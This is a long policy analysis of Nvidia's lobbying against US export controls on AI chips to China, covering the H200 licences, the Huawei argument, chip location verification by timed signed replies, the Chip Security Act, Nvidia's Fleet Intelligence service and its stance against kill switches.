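Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist", but Microsoft, one of its largest customers, supported the bill. Nvidia's claim is hard to reconcile with a shortage, because chips for China use factory time and memory that could go into chips for Americans. The claim is more plausible for older products that American customers have stopped ordering.

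Huang met Trump and Republican senators separately on 3 December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and told reporters that the GAIN AI Act would hurt the United States even more than the Diffusion Rule. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill a few days later. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill it. His public remarks make clear that he wanted the act dropped, but they don't establish that his lobbying caused Congress to drop it.

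### The H200 and the 2026 defence bill

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that it would judge each licence application separately. Among other conditions, Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it sold in America. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

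This was a large change, because the H200 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20, which the same administration had banned eight months earlier. Huang also tried to get permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration refused, according to the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors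 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

In July, Banks added another of his bills, the stricter AI OVERWATCH Act, to the Senate's new defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). The act would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-quality chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress was also discussing the Chip Security Act, which deals with checking where chips are. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the provisions on China, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

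On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The final text of the defence bill was due within days. The administration already refuses to let Blackwell chips go to China, so the ban would mainly stop this president or the next from changing that policy without Congress. The H200 would still be available case by case.

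### Do limits help Huawei?

Nvidia's main argument is that if American companies can't sell chips to China, Huawei will. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said on the 2025 earnings call that "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". By May 2026 he was saying this had already happened. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he said Huawei had just had a record year and was "flourishing in our absence".

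If Chinese developers can't get Nvidia's chips, Huawei could use the money from extra sales to design better chips and pay for more factories. More developers could also start writing software for Huawei's chips. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and moving a large project to another company's chips takes months. A Chinese developer who can't get Nvidia's chips has to do that work, which leaves more software ready for the next developer who wants to use Huawei's.

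Huang has some evidence for this. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The growing number of research papers that mention Huawei's Ascend 910 also fits his argument.

The best reply is that Huawei's sales are limited by supply rather than demand. Its manufacturing partners can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines because the Netherlands won't let ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, export them to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's chips would have about 5% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to about 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. McGuire supports the controls, and Huawei may have done better than he projected, but his estimates would have to be too low by a factor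 of ten or more for Huawei to replace Nvidia worldwide.

Suppose Huawei can make 800,000 chips a year and Chinese companies want two million. Huawei will sell all 800,000 whether or not Nvidia is allowed into the market. If Nvidia then sells China 500,000 chips, China gets more computing power and Huawei loses few sales. Nvidia's presence might still lower Huawei's prices and keep some programmers on Nvidia's CUDA software, so the argument about software is stronger than the argument about sales, at least for now. If Chinese factories catch up with demand, each Nvidia chip will start to displace a Huawei one, and Huang's argument will become much stronger.

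China's own policies also protect Huawei's market. Its government was aiming for self-sufficiency in chips years before the American controls, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after the US government allowed sales. So lifting the controls wouldn't necessarily restore Nvidia's 95% market share.

Others in the industry and in Washington disagree with Huang. David Feith, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, stressed in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that export controls are important for keeping America's technological, economic and national-security advantages. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers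 Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

### Should the world build on American chips?

Huang also argues that America is better off if other countries run their AI on American technology. He made this the first of three principles in his written testimony on 3 December 2026. In April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

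Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that the world's AI should run on American technology. The Biden White House defended the Diffusion Rule on the grounds that it should run "on American rails". But Biden's officials wanted foreign buyers to accept security standards in return for being allowed to place large orders, and Nvidia thought these conditions would drive buyers away.

Nvidia has a fairly good case against limits on sales to countries such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia, which have no large chip industry of their own. If American chips are hard to get, these countries have a reason to help Huawei or another supplier grow. The case is weaker for China, whose government intends to replace American chips as soon as it can. Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia would give the United States influence over them only if the United States were prepared to cut them off, and Nvidia has argued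 against that each time.

### Does China already have enough chips?

In the same Fox Business report, Huang said China had "all the chips they need" and so didn't need Nvidia's. On national security, he thought China had "more than ample" technology for its own needs.

He may be right about the army. A military could analyse satellite pictures or run a language model with a few thousand chips, and China makes many more than that. But companies that train frontier models and serve them to millions of people need hundreds of thousands, and several have said they don't have enough.

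- Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.
- DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, admits that the model knows less about the world than the best closed models and blames this on a smaller amount of training compute.
- Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the team's compute. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at under 20%.

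Developers may be inclined to blame their hardware, and all three statements predate the H200 licences. But later evidence also suggests that Chinese developers were short of chips. Chinese customers bought $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter of 2026. If each cost $30,000, that was about 80,000 H200s, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 36 days. Scott's opening statement also cited reports that Chinese developers were renting American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Companies probably wouldn't rent chips abroad if they had all the chips they needed.

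This argument also conflicts with Nvidia's others. If China doesn't need American chips, selling them there won't make it dependent on American technology, and Nvidia has no $50 billion market to lose.

### What do the lost sales cost?

Nvidia has warned since 2023 that export controls would cause American industry to permanently lose its place in one of the world's largest markets. Lower revenue leaves less money for research, so on this view the controls weaken the companies they are meant to protect.

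That worry was reasonable in 2023, when China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but it is much less so now. Licensed sales to China made up about 2.1% of revenue in the October 2026 quarter, as 黃 reported, and Nvidia expected revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter without them. The expected increase is roughly six times its licensed sales to China in the October quarter. Even if Nvidia captured all of Huang's $50 billion market, it would add about 11% to annual revenue at the October rate.

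Nvidia can make up some of the sales it loses to export limits. While customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, it can use much of the same factory capacity and memory to supply them. A sudden ban costs Nvidia more than a long-standing one because it can leave the company with finished chips that no one else wants, as happened with the H20 in April 2025. That is a good reason to give companies notice of new limits, but not to abandon limits altogether.

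### Keeping chips from China and making training safer

Most of this debate is about how to keep computing power from a rival country. Someone who worries about frontier AI for other reasons might instead want whoever trains the most capable models to do it carefully, in any country. Export controls do little to achieve that. Suppose a company in Texas and another in Shanghai each want to train the same dangerous model on 100,000 Blackwell chips. The controls stop the Shanghai company from buying the chips but place no conditions on the Texas company.

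Supporters can answer that the controls help with safety indirectly. Keeping chips scarce in China limits how many companies can reach the frontier. And if American developers are well ahead, they can spend a few months on testing without losing the lead. But this works only if they use the time for testing, which export law doesn't require. The controls may also make it harder to agree on safety with China. Beijing denounced the measures in the July defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

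Of Nvidia's arguments, the one about Huawei matters most for safety, because a developer that Nvidia turned away for not testing its models could go to another supplier. But other suppliers are short of chips too, so Nvidia could probably impose modest conditions without losing many customers.

Huang's wish for the world to build on American technology is a reason to attach safety conditions to chip sales. If most developers depend on Nvidia, its terms of sale reach most developers, including those in countries without AI laws. Nvidia presents this reach as an advantage for America but hasn't proposed using it for safety.

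The claim that China has enough chips has little bearing on whether a chipmaker's safety commitments should cover the computing power it sells. At most, it would mean that conditions on Nvidia's chips couldn't influence Chinese developers. The argument about lost revenue is also weak here. If customers had to assess their models, most could comply and keep buying, so Nvidia would lose far less revenue than under a ban on selling to a whole country.

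The Diffusion Rule was the closest the government came to combining the two aims. It included standards for protecting the weights of advanced closed models (the numbers that training produces) to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model. This protection is a safety measure wherever the model is trained, but it doesn't make the model itself less dangerous. In his statement, Finkle attacked the rule as a whole and did not discuss these standards.

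### What changed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in the House of Representatives, Nvidia announced that it had "confidence in Congress, working with the Administration, to establish appropriate limits", including on which chips companies can export to countries of concern and in what quantities. It also supported a law to back up the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access, which is the use of chips over a network without possessing them. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

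Nvidia's statement that Congress could set limits on quantities was a shift. Less than two years earlier, Finkle had complained of "bureaucratic control" over how companies market chips, and the Diffusion Rule's caps were the sort of limit Nvidia now said Congress could set. Nvidia also says in the announcement that it has always supported "first and best access" to its chips for American and allied customers, but it had opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made first access for Americans a legal duty. These positions are compatible if Nvidia objected to the government enforcing the priority, but then "always supported" leaves out enforcement, which is what mattered to the bill's sponsors.

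Huang's written statement to the Senate on 3 December commits him to less than the November announcement, which accepts that some limits on the types and numbers of chips are appropriate. "Whatever the policy outcome," Huang wrote, the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". Every company has to comply with the law, even if it thinks the law is foolish, and the statement would fit a policy with no limits. Neither document names a chip or a number, or promises that Nvidia will stop lobbying.

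Between the two, Huang told House lawmakers that banning all chip sales to China would speed up China's own industry. He agreed that national security required some boundaries but argued that American companies should compete "within those boundaries". So he seems to have changed his mind more about who should decide than about what they should decide. The timing also suggests a political motive, since Congress was about to settle the defence bill and both parties were angry with him. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) had already urged lawmakers to use the scandal, and had also criticised Washington for protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

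If Nvidia keeps to its new position, Congress will find it easier to limit sales to China, but that would not extend Nvidia's safety commitments to its chips. Nvidia promised to assess severe risks from its models without waiting for a law to require it, whereas it now says the government should set the limits on chips. The limits under discussion concern which countries get the chips, not how carefully buyers train their models.

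## Can a chip's location be checked, and why did Nvidia resist a mandate?

An export licence allows a seller to send chips to a particular buyer in a particular country, but the buyer can later divert them, which means moving them to a place or user that the seller could not lawfully have sold them to. Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, for example by sending someone to count the chips or by timing how fast a chip responds to a message. In May 2025 members of Congress proposed making such checks compulsory for exported accelerators. The chip industry opposed the bill, although Nvidia was soon building a tool that could do some of this checking.

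### Inspections and owners' statements

The simplest way to check where chips are is to visit the data centre. The owner gives the inspector a list of the serial numbers that should be on site, and the inspector picks some at random and looks for those chips in the racks. A fairly small sample can be enough. If a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and the owner has secretly sold 1,000 of them, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^50). If the owner has sold only 100, the chance drops to about 40%.

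This assumes that the inspector can tell when a chip is missing, which isn't always easy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

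Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for tampered labels and test whether the machines run. They rate these visits as highly effective, but too laborious and expensive for routine use. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so it would have to save visits for the riskiest exports.

An inspector can check a data centre by video instead of travelling there. Staff carry a camera through the building while the inspector tells them which rack to open or which code to hold up. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video, though real-time fakes are improving.

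Avellar and Grunewald also discuss random return requests. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a place such as the nearest American embassy. The deadline would leave little time to bring the chip back from another country first. Data centres are used to removing faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But in newer machines several chips share a board, so an owner might have to send more chips than BIS requested.

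The cheapest method is the owner's attestation, a signed statement that all the chips are accounted for. Its value depends on how much the owner would lose by lying. Microsoft would risk far more by lying about a data centre it runs in Malaysia than would a shell company set up last month to buy servers.

### Timing a signed reply

A newer method gets the evidence from the chip itself. Nvidia's recent accelerators each contain a secret key, a long number that the chip uses to sign messages. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature to prove which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to convert this delay into an estimate of distance.

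Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Since the message has to travel there and back, the chip can be no further away than

distance = 200 km per millisecond × delay ÷ 2

so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore, where there is a landmark server. If a chip replies in 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 km away and can't be in China. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds to reply. In practice it would take longer, perhaps 35, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds small delays.

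The owner can easily slow a reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour, so a chip in Johor can look as if it is in Shenzhen. Making a reply faster is much harder, because the chip can't sign the random number before it arrives and no other computer can sign it without the chip's key. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby. If the reply is slow, the chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor with a bad connection.

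This asymmetry is useful because smugglers need to make a distant chip look close, which is the difficult direction. Honest owners can pass fairly easily, even on a congested connection, because they can repeat the test and need only one quick reply in a hundred attempts.

The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 3 milliseconds, even a chip in the next room will appear to be up to 300 km away. The server could subtract those 3 milliseconds, but only if its operator is sure that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

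A margin of a few hundred kilometres matters little in Singapore, which is a long way from China, but Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a reply in 2 milliseconds wouldn't show which country the chip was in. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as feasible but relatively imprecise. Using more servers narrows down the location, because a chip within 200 km of one server and 150 km of another must be in the area where the two circles overlap.

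The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on earlier work by Brass and Aarne, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. At its October 2026 rate, Nvidia takes in $12.5 million about every 14 minutes. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100.

### How the timing method can fail

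The method assumes that the secret key never leaves the chip. If someone extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Johor could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. It also assumes that the owner can't remove the check by reinstalling older firmware. The H100 seems to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

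The landmark servers have to be trustworthy too, since anyone who took control of one could make it record whatever delay they liked.

A private cable could make some location systems place a chip closer than it is. The 26 milliseconds from Shenzhen is a physical limit, but these systems use past measurements instead, which give a more precise answer when everyone is honest. If replies from Shenzhen normally take 35 milliseconds, such a system will count each millisecond as about 74 km. An owner who leased an unusually direct cable might cut the delay to 27 milliseconds, and the system would then place the chip about 2,000 km away instead of 2,600.

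The physical limit is much harder to cheat. Even a radio signal travelling at the full speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, would take more than 17 milliseconds to make the round trip from Shenzhen, so a chip there still couldn't pass for one in Johor. A regulator would do best to use past measurements to spot oddities and the physical limit to decide whether a chip has passed.

A chip can reply to a location check only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so a smuggler could divert it on the way from the factory or unplug it after it has passed a test. BIS would therefore need a list of the chips that should be replying and would have to treat a long silence as a warning sign. Some chips would fail to reply for legitimate reasons, such as being broken or kept as spares.

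A failed location test only produces a report. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that most location schemes leave the next step to the exporter, a regulator or an inspector. It proposes building enforcement into the hardware instead, which leads to the separate dispute over remote disabling.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking chips with timed replies all the time, and with a video call or visit when something looks wrong. That seems sensible, because BIS can use the timed replies to decide where to send its few inspectors, and an inspector can find out why a chip has stopped replying.

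### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. His main partner was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a physicist by training. Republican senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobby group that supports the bill.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), every advanced AI chip would need some form of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the Act's passing. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with.

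The sponsors then loosened the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) allowed audits and owners' certifications as alternatives to timed replies. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

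| | Bill of May 2025 | Revision of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days after the law passes | One year after the law passes |
| Accepted checks | Location verification on the product | On-site audits, attestation by an approved company, timed replies, or another method that gives "significant confidence" |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule may require a report when a check fails |
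| Further measures to study | Include checking workloads and changing how illegally acquired chips function | Include protection against tampering, but workloads are no longer named |
| Limits | Covers exports | Covers exported data-centre chips, and does not direct the Commerce Department to require hardware changes or kill switches |

The revision leaves most of the important choices to the Commerce Department, which could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could require timed replies in Malaysia and accept an attestation from an American cloud company in Germany. It could also accept weak checks everywhere, so that no chip would have to verify its location even with the law in force. After consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the Commerce Secretary could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and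 certain other conditions were met.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) raises two practical objections to the March version of the bill. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The deadlines are also long, and Nvidia would sell several million more chips in the year before the requirement took effect. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but both objections are clear from the bill's text and also apply to the June revision.

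The bill's best route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July 2026, the managers of the Senate's 2027 version planned to include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

After Tim Scott approved on 3 December, all three were set to go into the final bill. Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act will therefore probably become law soon, but on 4 December Congress had not yet voted on the final package. The details could matter a great deal, because a bill that requires timed replies is much stronger than one that accepts any owner's signature.

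### Was a mandate infeasible?

Nvidia seems to have left most of the public argument against the bill to its trade associations. It is a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose president, John Neuffer, said in a 3 March statement that the association could not support "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). The SIA, CCIA and other trade associations also asked Congress to have the industry and NIST, the government's standards agency, evaluate the technology before requiring anything.

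It was fair to call timed replies "new", because nobody had used them to enforce export controls. "Untested" was also fair if it meant that nobody had tested them on millions of chips whose owners might cheat. "Potentially infeasible" was much harder to justify, because by then engineers had made a prototype work on the H100, and Nvidia had confirmed that it was developing a location check based on communication delays with its own servers.

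Foster's account makes the claim look even weaker. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment or confirmation.

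This is only Foster's memory of a private conversation, and he is a sponsor of the bill. It's also unclear what Nvidia's representatives thought they could do, because by the time of the interview the bill accepted inspections and attestations, which are obviously feasible. But his account fits with what Nvidia was building, and Nvidia had an easy opportunity to deny it.

The SIA and Nvidia's engineers could both have been right in a narrow sense, because locating a cooperative customer's chips is feasible, but guaranteeing that a well-funded smuggler can't fool the system is much harder. The trade associations opposed the bill and asked for more evaluation first. They could instead have asked for a law that accepted imperfect checks, which would still make smuggling more expensive.

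### Would customers stop trusting American chips?

The industry's other main objection is about trust. Neuffer warned that rushing to require unproven security features could undermine global confidence in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make Washington appear to be taking control of American AI technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more sympathetic to the bill's aims but also warns that badly designed rules could damage trust.

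Nvidia had good reason to worry about this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over supposed security risks in the H20 chip and pointed to American lawmakers' calls to track chips. A buyer in India or Saudi Arabia might reasonably wonder what else an American government could add once it had a way to send messages to every chip.

However, a timed reply reveals only which chip answered and roughly how far it is from the server, and an exporter applying for a licence already has to tell the American government where the chips are going. Nvidia's voluntary tool collects much more, including how heavily the chips are being used. A customer who objects to a location check ought to object more to that tool, unless the objection is to the government rather than to the data.

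Some companies think a mandate would increase trust. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that six of them wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill in June 2026. They argued that reliable checks would bring faster export approvals and bigger deals. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where American officials hesitate to approve large orders because they fear the chips will end up in China. The bill also calls for the Commerce Department to recommend looser export rules for chips that have the checks.

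A mandate would also let Nvidia check locations without losing customers to AMD, because the law would apply to both companies. At most, Nvidia would lose some customers to Huawei, which doesn't have many chips to spare.

Nvidia's fears about foreign customers were probably a sincere reason for resisting a mandate. Any company would also rather design its own checks than have a government agency design them. Another possible reason is that learning more about where its chips are could create legal obligations. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, a chipmaker is generally not liable for what happens after someone resells its chips unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert them, but it must ask questions if it sees warning signs. An automatic alert that 500 chips had stopped replying from Johor would be such a sign. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Nvidia, but it gives any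 seller a reason to prefer a tool that customers can decline.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and called it "opt-in". Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The general release in May 2026 covered Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

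For enforcement, the chip inventory and signed firmware check in Nvidia's monitoring software matter more than its readings of how hard chips are working. In the firmware check, the chip reports which firmware it is running and signs the report with its secret key. Nvidia's service then compares the result with a list of approved versions. Nvidia has also published the source code of the program that runs on customers' machines, so customers can see what it sends. Converge Digest lists two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, among the early users.

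When the service came out in May, the signed check worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. The H100 prototype showed that Hopper chips can sign such reports, so Nvidia could presumably add support for them.

A signed firmware report also contains nothing about where the chip is. To locate the chip, Fleet Intelligence needs other evidence, such as the machine's internet address or a timed reply. An internet address is weak evidence, because an owner can pass traffic through a computer in another country. A timed reply is much stronger. Nvidia has said the tool lets customers verify location, but its November announcement didn't explain how.

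On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced new compliance posts and said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said that it would continue to visit customers' sites after shipment and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

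This is a tiny share of what Nvidia has sold. Nvidia's chips provide three-fifths of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about 12 million H100s based on Epoch AI's total for May 2026. If its average chip is 1.5 times as fast as an H100, that is about 8 million chips, and Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 1% of them. Its coverage is also small compared with recent sales. If two-thirds of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter came from chips at $40,000 each, it sold about 1.8 million of them, or 100,000 every five days.

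The chips it covers are also unlikely to be the ones that BIS most needs to check, because enrollment has been voluntary until now and a smuggler wouldn't have enrolled. The new requirement is therefore an improvement, since some neoclouds operate in the countries through which smugglers send chips.

On a plain reading, Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover an American neocloud's data centre in Malaysia, or a foreign university, telecoms company or reseller that isn't a neocloud. Nvidia's statement on the requirement gives no start date or penalty for refusing, and it doesn't specify whether the rule applies to chips that customers already own. Nvidia could enforce it by refusing new orders, but that would matter less to a company set up to buy one shipment and disappear than to a neocloud that wanted to keep growing.

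The announcement also makes the feasibility argument hard to maintain, because Nvidia is requiring location checks from its foreign neoclouds while its trade association calls them potentially infeasible. Nvidia could still argue that a company should be free to decide which customers need checking. That objection would be more honest, but weak after Huang told senators that he believed people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China.

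### What location has to do with safety

Even a perfect location check would show Nvidia or BIS only where every chip was, not what anyone was training. A chip in Johor gives the same reply whether it is being used to design a virus, to recommend videos or not at all.

A location check wouldn't show who was using the chip. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass every location test because they are in Malaysia. For this reason, the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

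Knowing where chips are is still useful for safety, in a more limited way. The June revision of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Officials could then rule out foreign sites too small for a very large training run and ask the owners of the others what their chips were for. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that governments could reuse these methods to monitor a future international agreement on AI, since a limit on large training runs would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were.

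But the record would leave out chips in the United States, where many of the biggest training runs take place. That makes sense for a bill designed to catch smugglers, but a safety regulator would want to start with those chips.

To learn how chips are used, someone has to look at the customer or the work. Avellar and Grunewald discuss comparing a buyer's stated purpose with its line of business, which they rate as not very effective, and auditing how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer, which they rate somewhat higher. Such an audit could show that a supposed video-game company was renting 30,000 chips for three months. It wouldn't show whether the resulting model was dangerous, but it would give a supplier good reason to ask.

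The original Chip Security Act would also have required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what kind of computation a chip is doing. This was only a study, meant to help enforce export controls, but it was the part of the bill most relevant to what people train on Nvidia's chips. The June revision omits the study.

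## Why does Nvidia say chips should have no kill switches?

A location check can show that a chip has moved, but it can't stop anyone from using the chip. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that someone other than the owner could slow down or disable remotely, a control that opponents call a kill switch. Nvidia rejected the idea in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Some of Reber's arguments are strong, but he groups together several designs with very different risks.

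### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Nvidia faced demands from two governments that summer. In the US, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. Neither required a kill switch, but CSIS explains that under the original bill, officials would also have studied features such as throttling (slowing a chip down) and could have required them within two years. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report that the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

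Some people outside government openly favoured disabling chips. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes growing research on chips that a government could track and switch off. It also describes a working paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that argued for such measures on grounds of international security.

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. The regulator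 offered no evidence that the H20 contained either technology, and Nvidia's ability to build a remote shut-off would not show that it had built one.

The summons itself carried no penalty, and the likely fines were trivial for Nvidia, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

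Reber's post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, followed on 5 August in English and Chinese, as BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* reported. The post's central claim is that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia was reassuring Beijing that its chips have no such features and advising Washington that they should not have them.

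### Four designs

Reber describes the proposals as controls that could disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". That phrase combines disabling a chip with doing so secretly. But a government could openly require a shut-off, and a chip could report on itself without anyone being able to disable the chip.

| Design | How it works | If the owner disconnects the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Secret backdoor | Someone has access that the owner doesn't know about | The intruder loses access, but the owner has no reason to disconnect |
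| Disclosed remote shut-off | The owner knows that an authority can send a command to stop the chip | The command never arrives and the chip keeps working |
| Renewable licence | The chip stops or slows down unless it receives fresh permission | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Reporting only | The chip sends signed facts about itself, such as which firmware it runs | The reports stop and the chip keeps working |

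A smuggler can block a remote shut-off command by unplugging the network cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore say in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires.

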